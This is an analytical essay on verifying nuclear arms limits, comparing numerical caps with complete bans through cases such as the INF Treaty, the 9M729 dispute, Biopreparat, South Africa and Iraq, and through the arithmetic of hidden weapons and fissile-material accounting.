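Wiesner calculated that 1,000 attacking missiles, landing a mile from the target on average, would have a 90 percent chance of reducing 200 protected missiles to 10. He thought a modest inspection effort would detect a build-up of that size. But he also told readers to treat such calculations with considerable suspicion, because accuracy is hard to determine and changes as missiles develop. As missiles become more accurate, an agreement may tolerate much less cheating ten years after it is signed than it did at the start, even if both sides have complied.

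Multiple warheads have a similar effect. If every missile carries four, the 3,900 warheads needed against 1,000 targets fit on 975 missiles, which is within the cap. Capping warheads instead of missiles does not solve the problem. Under a cap of 1,000 warheads, each side could have 250 four-warhead missiles. An attacker could use 975 warheads against those 250 targets and leave only two or three missiles, carrying about 10 warheads. The agreement has to discourage putting many warheads on one exposed missile as well as limit the total.

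Schelling also assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least can't see between salvoes which targets it has destroyed. If it could, it would waste no shots on destroyed targets and would need only about 1,410 missiles to reduce the victim's 1,000 missiles to 10, so it would have to hide about 410. But the victim might launch its surviving missiles between salvoes, so this works only if the first salvo also prevents or delays a response.

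### Submarines and missile defences

If the attacker can't find the victim's last 10 missiles, hiding extra missiles of its own won't help it, however many it hides. This is why Schelling welcomed missile submarines on both sides. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) described the new approach to arms control as protecting each side's ability to retaliate instead of reducing it. By the same reasoning, Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union discovered a method first, but that Americans should perhaps hope the search failed.

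Submarines make the agreement much less sensitive to hidden missiles, but more sensitive to secret advances in submarine tracking. A hundred missiles on five submarines are only five targets once an enemy knows where the submarines are. Counting missiles would not reveal such an advance, because the side that made it would not need to build extra missiles and might not even be breaking the treaty.

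Inspections can cause a similar problem on land. Schelling observed that if an enemy can hit anything it locates, mobile missiles have to stay hidden, even from inspectors. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilized a large part of the American B-36 bomber force. He thought it was better that neither side could know exactly when the other was immobilized in this way. Here the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe directly threatens the premise that enough weapons would survive an attack.

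Missile defences reduce how many of the missiles that survive a first strike reach their targets. If a defence stops 90 percent of them, the victim needs 100 survivors for 10 to get through. Under a cap of 1,000, the attacker then has to hide about 950 missiles instead of 2,900. Under a cap of 100, the victim needs every one of its missiles to survive. Wiesner therefore wanted any agreement on missiles to ban effective defences too. A secret defence could matter more than a secret missile force, because it would make every missile the attacker already had more useful.

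### Several rivals and slow violations

With more than two nuclear powers, a country has to consider whether others might attack together. Wiesner's objectives for an agreement included denying any single country or "probable coalition" the power to defeat another major nation. If three rivals have 1,000 missiles each and two of them join forces, they have 2,000 lawful missiles and still need 1,900 hidden ones to disarm the third. If each has 100, the two have 200, which is enough to disarm the third without cheating. Each country could then argue that it needs a higher limit than either of the others.

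Small violations can also add up. In 1984 Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi proposed that monitoring of a ban on producing nuclear explosives would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production worth more than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That would let about 1 percent a year escape reliable detection, and Krass estimates that 1 percent of the stockpile could make at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. But he adds that a cheater would also have to build the weapons and missiles secretly and work them into its military plans, which is much harder than producing the material. Brown worried about the politics, because a president who called such monitoring adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

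A hidden stock becomes more dangerous if lawful stocks later fall. One equal to 10 percent of today's lawful arsenal adds a tenth to the cheater's strength. If both sides then cut their lawful arsenals by 90 percent, the same hidden stock doubles the cheater's strength. Negotiators who plan further cuts therefore have to judge a violation against the planned limits as well as the one in force when it happens. Schelling made the related point in Daedalus that an advantage is easier to gain when both sides have few weapons, so arms races might be more violent if they started from a low level.

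### Violations that change no military balance

A violation can damage an agreement even if it leaves the military balance unchanged. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, warned that a sudden increase in Soviet nuclear capabilities would be highly destabilizing, especially if Moscow revealed it during a crisis. If the United States could still retaliate, 100 extra missiles would not give Moscow a reason to attack, but American leaders would have to ask what else they had missed. If inspectors are known to find only a small fraction of hidden missiles, finding one is evidence that there are many more.

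Krass describes three American schools of thought about violations. The "substantive" school worries only about violations with military effects. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated SALT I, took this view when he dismissed the Reagan administration's charges against Moscow as having no substantial military significance. The "legalistic" school objects to every violation, arguing that a government that ignores small ones will not be believed when it objects to large ones. The "metaphysical" school doubts that monitoring can ever show compliance. Amrom Katz expressed this view when he said that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". As Krass says, this is true by definition, however good the monitoring was.

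As the legalistic school points out, a government that gets no response to a trivial violation may conclude that its rivals are unlikely to respond to a serious one, which lowers r in the earlier calculation. But catching every small violation requires more sensitive monitoring, which also produces more false alarms. Krass prefers the substantive approach for that reason. A government can still protest a small violation, or respond with a small measure of its own, without treating it as grounds for leaving the agreement.

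Paul Nitze, a leading opponent of SALT II, used the case for tolerance against the treaty. He argued that if weapons beyond a minimum deterrent have no significance, then none of the treaty's limits was strategically significant either. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks extra missiles never matter, but it has less force against Schelling's arithmetic, in which 100 hidden missiles make little difference to a force of 1,000 but 2,900 would make a great deal of difference. A cap can keep both sides well below 2,900 hidden missiles even if it can't rule out 100. It would still not satisfy people who think a visible lead in missiles lets a government bully others without firing any.

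During the Senate hearings on SALT II, a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be content to hear that he had been "adequately" faithful. He answered that it would depend on the alternative. The Senate's alternative to a treaty under which some Soviet missiles might go undetected was no agreed limit on Soviet missiles.

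## Why a complete ban can be easier to verify than a cap

Any missile that inspectors see under a total ban is a violation, whereas most of those they see under a cap are lawful. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, concluded during the INF Treaty negotiations in 1987 that policing a total ban is easier than enforcing a numerical limit, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Verification: With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*. John Rhinelander, legal adviser to the American negotiators in 1972, warned that under the planned START limit of about 6,000 warheads, procedures strict enough to catch the 6,001st would be almost impossibly cumbersome.

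### One photograph under two treaties

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile on a lorry. If analysts are sure what the photograph shows, it proves a violation of a ban, but not of a cap of 700 missiles. If a government has 700 lawful missiles and 50 hidden ones, and the satellite is equally likely to photograph any of them, the chance that the missile in the photograph is a hidden one is only one in 15. To prove a violation of the cap by counting, analysts need pictures of 701 different missiles, taken within too short a time for any missile to be driven from one place to another and counted twice.

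Verifying a cap also requires much better satellites than verifying a ban. If a country has 750 missiles under a cap of 700, satellites with a 90 percent chance of detecting each missile on a given day will find 675 on average and almost never the 701 needed to prove a violation. Under a ban, finding one missile is enough. If the country hides 50, satellites with only a 5 percent chance of detecting each one will find at least one 92 percent of the time, assuming the detections are independent.

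The chance of catching a violation, p in the earlier condition for deterrence, equals s times c. Here s is the chance that monitoring picks up some trace of the violation, and c is the chance that others can then show that the trace is evidence of a violation. In the photograph example, the ban raises c almost to one and does not change s.

A well-designed cap can recover part of a ban's advantage. Under START I, the two sides put a unique serial number on every mobile long-range missile, and Ifft reports that this worked so well that New START extended it to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. An inspector who finds a missile without a valid number has found a violation, however many lawful missiles there are. A treaty can also confine lawful missiles to listed bases. But inspectors can read a missile's number only up close, and mobile missiles sometimes have to leave their bases,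 so a satellite photograph of a missile is still much weaker evidence of a violation under a cap than under a ban.

### What a ban shuts down

A missile force needs a factory, test flights, trained crews and depots. Under a cap these all exist lawfully, and a cheater can use them for its extra missiles. A missile leaving the factory may be a lawful replacement for an old one, and a test of a lawful missile also shows whether hidden missiles of the same type still work. Under a ban, the factory and the test flight are themselves violations. If each of the four had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the cheater, a banned programme that needed all four would have a 59 percent chance of exposure. If only the secret depot were unlawful, as it might be under a cap, the chance would be 20 percent.

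A ban also makes informants more useful. A worker who assembles missiles under a cap of 700 can't tell whether a given missile is the 701st, but under a ban everyone on the assembly line could know that the work is illegal. Ifft wants governments to write treaty obligations into domestic law, partly because citizens would then be more likely to report violations.

These advantages shrink if the cheater keeps some of its old missiles, because it then needs no factory and can skip the tests. Woolf notes that American officials did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START, and worried that some had gone uncounted. By 2010 they worried much less, partly because any such missiles would be old and probably badly maintained. A ban should speed up that decay by closing the lawful workshops, but this won't help against a state that plans to use its hidden missiles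 within a year or two.

### From 100 warheads to none

The INF Treaty is a good test of these claims because its negotiators switched from a cap to a ban late in the talks and had to revise their verification plans. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, but at Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev settled on a cap of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three warheads, so Gorbachev offered to keep only 33, all in Asia. The United States could store 100 single-warhead missiles at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. When Washington included this cap in a draft treaty in March 1987, it added a written statement that it still preferred a total ban because verification would be easier, according to the Los Angeles Times'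 *Reagan Signals Arms Progress*.

There were other reasons to prefer zero. The SS-20 was mobile and easy to conceal, so Moscow could have moved the 33 missiles within range of Europe, and the missiles already threatened Japan and China. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that both countries pressed Moscow to accept a global ban. They argued that a finite number would be harder to verify and did not mention that they were targets. The verification argument was partly a polite way to ask Moscow to remove that threat, though this does not make the argument wrong.

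Gorbachev accepted a global ban in July 1987, and a month later the United States proposed far fewer inspections. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, a State Department spokeswoman explained that eliminating the missiles and their infrastructure would leave fewer opportunities to cheat. The new plan dropped the inspectors each side would have stationed in the other's missile plants to enforce the limit of 100 warheads. It also suited American and European officials who feared Soviet inspectors would spy on unrelated facilities. A ban can therefore ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who only have to confirm that a weapon is absent may need to see less of the remaining forces.

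### Watching the gates at Votkinsk

The final treaty brought back factory inspections because the ban did not cover everything that looked like an SS-20. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk kept making a legal long-range missile, and the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) gave the United States the right to monitor any plant whose legal missiles had a stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. In return, the Soviet Union could monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II.

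This is called *portal monitoring*. The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988. They could watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A scanner called CargoScan was supposed to confirm that each missile leaving by rail was not an SS-20. It came into use late, after arguments about how it would operate, and according to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents of the treaty in Washington seized on the delay as evidence that peace was not verifiable.

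Destroying the declared missiles was simpler. Each side reported how many it had and where they were. Inspectors checked these figures in 1988, confirmed the destruction and returned to the bases after they closed. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846, for a total of 2,692. Both countries could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

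The 2,692 missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty were only those the two sides had declared. Inspectors could visit only sites designated in the treaty, so finding an SS-20 anywhere else depended on satellites and spies. Inspections ended in May 2001.

### The 9M729 dispute

American intelligence believes Russia was secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, with a range the INF Treaty banned. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let both sides test these from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range.

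A single sighting of the missile was not enough to prove a violation, because its range could not be seen. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which one test flight is unlikely to reveal. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the canister of the 9M729 and said the missile was longer than a similar, lawful one only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials did not attend, and the Americans argued that seeing the canister could not establish how far the missile flew.

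A ban on one class of weapon must define that class, and weapons near the edge of the definition can be as hard to judge as extra missiles under a cap. In 1988, American senators noticed a gap of this kind in the INF Treaty. A ballistic missile that had flown even once beyond 5,500 kilometres counted as long-range, so the treaty did not limit it even if all its later flights were within the banned range.

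The dispute lasted more than a decade:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Tests that raise American concern begin, according to press reports |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration starts to brief members of Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia, which denies any violation |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia |
| November 2016 | The treaty's compliance commission meets without progress |
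| December 2016 | Russia apparently begins to deploy the missile |
| Late 2017 | Washington names the 9M729; Russia admits that it exists but later claims a range below 480 kilometres |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia has never accepted the American account, which rests on intelligence that the public has not seen in full. If that account is correct, satellites and other national technical means revealed suspicious activity while Russia was still testing the missile, years after the last inspector had left. The response was slower. It was December 2017 before the Trump administration announced research on a missile of its own and economic measures against the Russian organizations involved. Mayhew and colleagues recommend taking such disputes to confidential talks early, before positions harden in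 public. That is sensible, but American officials had raised this dispute with Russia for a year before they went public, and had made no progress.

Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. Henry Kissinger had made a similar point to the Senate in 1988, when he said that other Soviet missiles and aircraft could take over the SS-20's missions. Like a small violation of a cap, this violation of a ban could not change the military balance much, because both sides still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The treaty ended anyway because Washington would not stay bound by a limit it thought Russia was ignoring. Trump also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the same range.

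### Hidden programmes under complete bans

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and secretly developed biological weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. In December 1985 Reagan charged the Soviet Union with violating the convention, in a report quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (2026). Despite years of suspicion, Western governments began to learn the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

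A photograph of a Biopreparat plant would have proved little, because the same fermenters can grow microbes for weapons or for vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. Although the weapons were completely illegal, legal work still provided much of the cover that a ban is supposed to remove.

Biopreparat is an easy case for critics of bans because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Syria is a harder case because the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile, which an international operation removed from the country by mid-2014. Inspectors then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and Syria's repeated amendments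 did not resolve them. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

The ban helped the inspectors in one respect. If Syria had been allowed to keep a few tonnes of nerve agent, it could have attributed suspicious traces to its lawful stock. Under the ban, each unexplained trace was evidence of an incomplete declaration. But inspectors could not tell from this evidence where the missing chemicals were. Ifft considers finding undeclared items one of the most difficult tasks in verification, especially when they are small and easy to hide.

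OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had also used chlorine as a weapon, but waterworks and factories all over the world hold it lawfully. The convention forbids anyone to use it as a weapon, and inspectors cannot tell from a cylinder in a warehouse what its owner intends. So a ban raises c a great deal for sarin or an SS-20, but much less for chlorine or a fermenter, and it may hardly change s for a well-hidden depot.

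A ban may not deter cheating better than a cap, even where it makes cheating easier to prove. Suppose monitoring has a 60 percent chance of finding a trace of cheating, and a trace proves a violation half the time under a cap and every time under a ban. The chance of catching a cheater is then 30 percent under the cap and 60 percent under the ban. If undetected cheating is worth 10 under the cap and the penalty for getting caught is 30, deterrence requires a 25 percent chance of catching the cheater, as before, so the cap deters cheating. If undetected cheating is worth 20 under the ban, the required chance is 40 percent, and the ban deters it too. But if it is worth 90 under the ban, the required chance rises to 75 percent, and the ban's 60 percent is too low.

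Cheating on the INF Treaty probably brought little gain, but cheating on a ban on all nuclear weapons could bring far more. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2016), a UNIDIR survey, Caughley expects the stakes of breakout to be considerable when a nuclear-armed state gives up its last weapons.

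## Whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable

If governments dismantled every nuclear weapon, people would still know how to build them. Schelling started from this fact in his 1962 article *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. Disarmed countries could still threaten to rearm, so the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how much a country could gain by rearming first. The question became topical again in 2007, when Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and two other senior American statesmen called for a world without nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that none of the new proposals explained why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

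### The race to rearm

Schelling thought of a country's nuclear potential as a schedule of how many weapons it could build by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has built weapons before, might now need a few weeks. Once a major war looked likely, a responsible government would have to assume that others were rearming, and would start too. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, threaten to do so unless they stopped rearming, or attack their leaders and demand surrender. It could describe any of these as self-defence. Schelling expected that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because at least ten countries would keep plans for rapid rearmament and for attacks on each other's nuclear sites.

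How fast a country could rearm depends mostly on how soon it could get *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that every nuclear weapon needs. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, estimated these times:

| Starting point | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Developing country with little or no nuclear industry | Five years or more for a workable bomb |
| Industrialized country with no nuclear facilities | One to two years for a few bombs' worth of material |
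| Industrialized country with a power reactor or large research reactor | Six to twelve months for the material |
| Industrialized country with a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium | One to two months for large quantities of material |
| Country with a stock of HEU or separated plutonium | Material available at once |

A former nuclear power might need only a month to design and build the bomb itself, and it could do most of this work while producing the fissile material.

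Suppose two former nuclear powers can each build a first bomb in 60 days and another every week after that. If one starts three weeks early, it will have three bombs before its rival has any. If the rival's programme depends on two sites, the leader can destroy both and keep its monopoly. If the rival has ten, at least seven survive and the leader may soon face retaliation.

Fear of rearming second can start a race to rearm even if nobody wants one. Suppose a government loses 100 if it waits while its rival rearms, 20 if both rearm, and 5 if it rearms because of a false alarm. Rearming is then the better choice if the government thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that its rival has already started. If it would lose only 25 by waiting while its rival rearms, it could wait until that chance reached 50 percent.

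### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Jonathan Schell, an American writer, proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries eliminate their nuclear weapons but stay ready to rebuild them within weeks. A country that cheated would then gain only a brief lead, so countries would have little reason to cheat. In the example above, Schell's proposal makes coming second less harmful.

Fetter describes an arrangement in which each country would keep a small stock of plutonium cores and other bomb parts in separate stores under international monitoring. If one country removed its parts, alarms would go off in the others, which would assemble their own weapons and disperse them. No country would need to hide bombs to guard against cheating by others.

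The stores would have to survive an attack by the first country to rearm. Fetter suggests using many sites, burying them deeply or moving the parts quickly in an emergency. But monitors have to know where the stores are, and moving the parts during a crisis could look like preparation for war. Countries would also want to keep weapons laboratories and factories for bomb components, which would help hide a secret programme, as they would under a cap.

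Fetter thinks this arrangement may need less political change than other safeguards. It would still need rivals to agree in advance on how to behave in a crisis, so that one country's precautions did not set off an arms race. Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that countries might respond to a crisis with a "rearmament agreement". All sides would quickly build small deterrent forces, under the inspections that had verified their disarmament.

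### Enforcement and the value of a few bombs

In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton did not expect verification to be perfect, so they asked how governments could enforce a ban and what would have to change politically before they accepted one. Enforcement is especially hard against the five permanent members of the UN Security Council because each can veto action against itself. The great powers would also have to make progress on disputes that could lead to war, such as the one over Taiwan.

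Better enforcement would increase L, the violator's loss from getting caught. If undetected cheating is worth 90, raising L from 30 to 270 cuts the chance of detection needed to deter it from 75 percent to 25 percent, provided the response is certain. Fetter considers mutual defence pledges and an international nuclear force as means of enforcement, but notes the paradox that states that trusted one another enough to set these up would already think cheating highly unlikely.

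Bollfrass (2009) argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, that a few bombs would be worth much less than Schelling supposed. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he pointed out that destroying cities has not won wars. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. A few nuclear weapons would not defeat large armies, so a violator might provoke a conventional war it could not win.

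This is a good reason to doubt that every government would rush to rearm, but it does not remove the danger. In Schelling's scenario, the first bombs are used to destroy nuclear facilities, which takes far fewer weapons than defeating an army. A government might also make concessions to save a city even if it expected to win the war.

Bollfrass assumes that the major powers would have agreed on strong enforcement and that U.S.-Russian relations would have improved, because otherwise they would never have disarmed. This is a plausible account of how disarmament could begin, but it doesn't show that good relations would last. Fetter warns that the mere possibility of hidden weapons could destroy confidence if relations worsened. Schelling asked how other countries would react if a political party campaigned to leave the treaty.

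Supporters of disarmament have long disagreed about how much politics has to change. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) distinguishes those who focus on the weapons from those who focus on the political conditions that lead governments to want them. Fetter's view lies between the two. He thinks abolition requires all the nuclear powers to get along as well as the United States, Britain and France did in 1996, but he expects verified reductions to help build the trust this would take.

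A disarmed world could also be less stable than today's and still be less dangerous. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of a war with ten nuclear explosions, and the armed world had a 0.1 percent chance of a war with 3,000, the expected number of explosions a year would be 0.1 in the disarmed world and three in the armed one. Nobody knows the real probabilities. In 2009, Schelling preferred to keep what he called the "nuclear quiet", because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years. Carlson (2018), in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout*, attributes this record partly to luck. Schelling also saw no sign of a new arms race among the nuclear powers. That is harder to say now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces has expired.

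### Missing plutonium

A government can show inspectors the weapons it is dismantling, but it is much harder to show that it has no others. To look for hidden weapons, inspectors can compare the fissile material a country has declared with the amount it should have produced. However, even the country doesn't know exactly how much it produced.

The United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996. Fetter reports that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes. It had 99.5 tonnes in stock and estimated that another 9.1 tonnes had gone into nuclear tests, waste, transfers abroad and other uses. That left an *inventory difference* of 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of the total. This would be enough for 700 bombs at 4 kilograms each, or 350 at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in making a first bomb.

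There was no evidence that anyone had lost or stolen this plutonium. Fetter attributes most or all of the discrepancy to errors in measurement and records, including overestimates of what reactors had produced and underestimates of what had ended up in waste. But if a country hid enough plutonium for 100 bombs, inspectors could not distinguish it from an error of this size.

The accounts for highly enriched uranium are probably worse, because the United States did not measure how much went into waste. Russian records may be even less reliable, since Soviet plant managers who exceeded their quota in a good year may have reported less than they produced and stored the surplus for a bad one. Fetter calculates that a 5 percent error in American or Russian stocks would amount to enough material for about 5,000 bombs, and the same error in British, French or Chinese stocks to enough for about 100.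 The second figure casts doubt on Bollfrass's claim that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon.

Physical evidence can help when records are missing or false. The graphite in an old reactor, for example, changes as the reactor runs, so inspectors can use it to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. But the estimate may be wrong by about 10 percent. For a reactor that made 10 tonnes, that is an error of one tonne, enough for 250 bombs.

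Some fissile material would probably remain in lawful use even if nuclear weapons were abolished. According to Carlson, naval programmes held 16 percent of the world's plutonium and HEU in 2013, mostly as fuel for submarines and other ships, compared with 13 percent in active warheads. Unless navies gave up this fuel, inspectors would have to make sure none of it went into bombs.

Finished bombs are even easier to hide than bomb production. Fetter notes that several would fit in a delivery lorry and that a country could store them in any basement. A few trusted people could look after them, replacing some parts every 20 or 30 years, whereas a new weapons programme would need several hundred scientists and technicians. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the secret, a group of ten would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping it, compared with about 5 percent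 for a group of 300.

A ban therefore works much better against new production than against bombs a country secretly kept. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding such bombs, L, the loss from being caught, has to be 19 times as large as the gain from cheating. Few enforcement schemes could reliably impose a loss that large on a great power.

Other countries may learn little from years of inspections that find no hidden bombs. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival kept some bombs, and that if it did, inspectors would have a 2 percent chance of finding them each year. After ten years without a discovery, the government should still put the chance that its rival kept bombs at about 17 percent. If inspectors would have a 20 percent chance each year, the government's estimate should fall to about 3 percent.

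Fetter's main recommendation is to start the accounting while arsenals are still large. A country with thousands of weapons has little reason to lie about a few dozen, so others are more likely to believe its early figures. Inspectors who have checked those figures for decades can better judge the last few hundred weapons.

### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s (some counts include a seventh, unfinished device). It secretly took them apart in 1990 and 1991 and destroyed most of the weapon records. It then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for all but five of its members, and declared its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs. VERTIC (2021) calls South Africa's case the only practical experience of checking how much fissile material a country had enriched outside international safeguards.

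In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium accounts of two South African enrichment plants, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, recounts in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme the following March. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, later said in an interview hosted by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that if de Klerk had not done so, the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself. South Africa had too much highly enriched uranium for its research reactor alone.

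The enrichment plants still had records from the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require countries to keep them for only five years. The IAEA reported that its team checked samples of these records for consistency and studied the periods when production had fluctuated. In 1993 it concluded that the pilot plant could have produced about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. Fetter gives the acceptable margin as 25 kilograms, the IAEA's measure of one bomb's worth.

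This result relied on operating records that the IAEA judged authentic. A separate comparison of the uranium entering and leaving the plant was much less certain, because the operators had kept poor records of the composition of the leftover uranium. Inspectors could have measured all 370 tonnes of leftover uranium in its roughly 600 cylinders, but the IAEA decided this would cost too much. The agency's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where it found no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

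American and Russian stocks are about a thousand times larger than South Africa's few hundred kilograms of HEU. If the margin of error grew in proportion, it would rise from one bomb's worth of material to a thousand bombs' worth. South Africa also had unusually little reason to cheat. Fetter points out that it faced no nuclear-armed enemy, and that its government was more worried about who would control the weapons during the transition to majority rule. The case is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could satisfy two nuclear-armed rivals.

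### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had much less choice about its inspections. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors removed tonnes of nuclear material and, according to Fetter, were confident by 1996 that they had uncovered every significant nuclear weapons facility. They left in 1998 and returned in late 2002. As an invasion approached, Iraq began to cooperate extensively. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA could then thoroughly document the absence of any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003.

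The nuclear inspectors therefore came about as close to proving absence as inspectors can. They still could not rule out every hidden laboratory, and doubts about chemical and biological weapons were greater, partly because Iraq had destroyed many of these without inspectors present. Carlson explains that inspectors can't directly prove that a hidden programme doesn't exist, so they look for signs that one would probably leave. If a government expects its opponent to hide those signs well, it learns little when inspectors find none. One of Kelley's lessons is that other countries may not accept that a country has disarmed, even when it has.

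The belief that Iraq had hidden weapons was only one cause of the war, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. But the case shows that a ban can fail through false suspicion as well as cheating. Iraq could not build a nuclear arsenal before the invasion, whereas a former nuclear power under the same suspicion might be able to build a bomb in a month, and its accusers might start rearming before inspectors had finished. Fetter wants an agreement to give the inspection agency time to investigate fully before anyone responds, but that is hard to arrange if waiting a month could let a rival rearm first.

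### Very small arsenals

Keeping ten or twenty weapons each might be a safer step on the way to zero, depending mostly on where countries keep them. Suppose two rivals each keep ten bombs at two air bases. Either could destroy the other's entire force with a few bombs while still complying with the limit. At zero, a country that had complied would first have to build bombs, which would give others time to notice.

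A small arsenal could be more stable than zero if the bombs were on submarines that the other side could not find, because a rival that hid some bombs would not gain a monopoly. But a country with only two submarines may have one in port, and an enemy that finds the other can destroy the whole force.

Storing warheads away from their missiles is another possible intermediate step. It gives leaders more time to think, but Schelling worried that it also gives an attacker more ways to disable each weapon. The attacker could destroy the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. If each of these had an independent 20 percent chance of being destroyed, the weapon would be usable 51 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if the missile were the only target.

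According to Carlson, an international commission proposed much higher limits in 2009, to be reached by 2025. The United States and Russia would have 500 weapons each, and all other nuclear-armed states together would have no more than 1,000. The proposal was not carried out. If the United States had only 500 lawful weapons, its 1996 inventory difference would be enough material to make more bombs than that. This would matter much less if enough of Russia's 500 weapons could survive an attack.

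Countries could eliminate their land-based weapons first and then give up their last submarine missiles together, to avoid relying on a few exposed weapons as they go from 500 to zero.

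## What American and Russian nuclear caps show, 1972 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, never tried to cut their long-range nuclear forces to the small numbers at which a few hidden missiles could be decisive. Even their lowest cap, 1,550 deployed warheads each, left both with missile submarines at sea and hundreds of other targets that an attacker would have to destroy. By Schelling's reasoning, limits this high should survive some cheating. The two countries negotiated five main agreements of this kind:

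| Agreement | Main limits for each side | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Its five-year term ran out |
| ABM Treaty | 200 interceptors against missiles, later 100 | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Signed in 1979, never in force | The United States abandoned it in 1986 |
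| START I | 1,600 launchers and bombers, 6,000 warheads | 1994–2009 | Its 15-year term ran out |
| New START | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | 2011–2026 | Its term ran out after the one extension it allowed |

### Counting launchers because satellites could see them

A *launcher* is whatever fires a missile, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube. Silos take months to build and never move, and submarines take years to build in a few known shipyards, so satellites could be used to count both. But satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The Heritage Foundation explained in 1987 that negotiators counted launchers in the SALT agreements because they could not verify warheads without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused.

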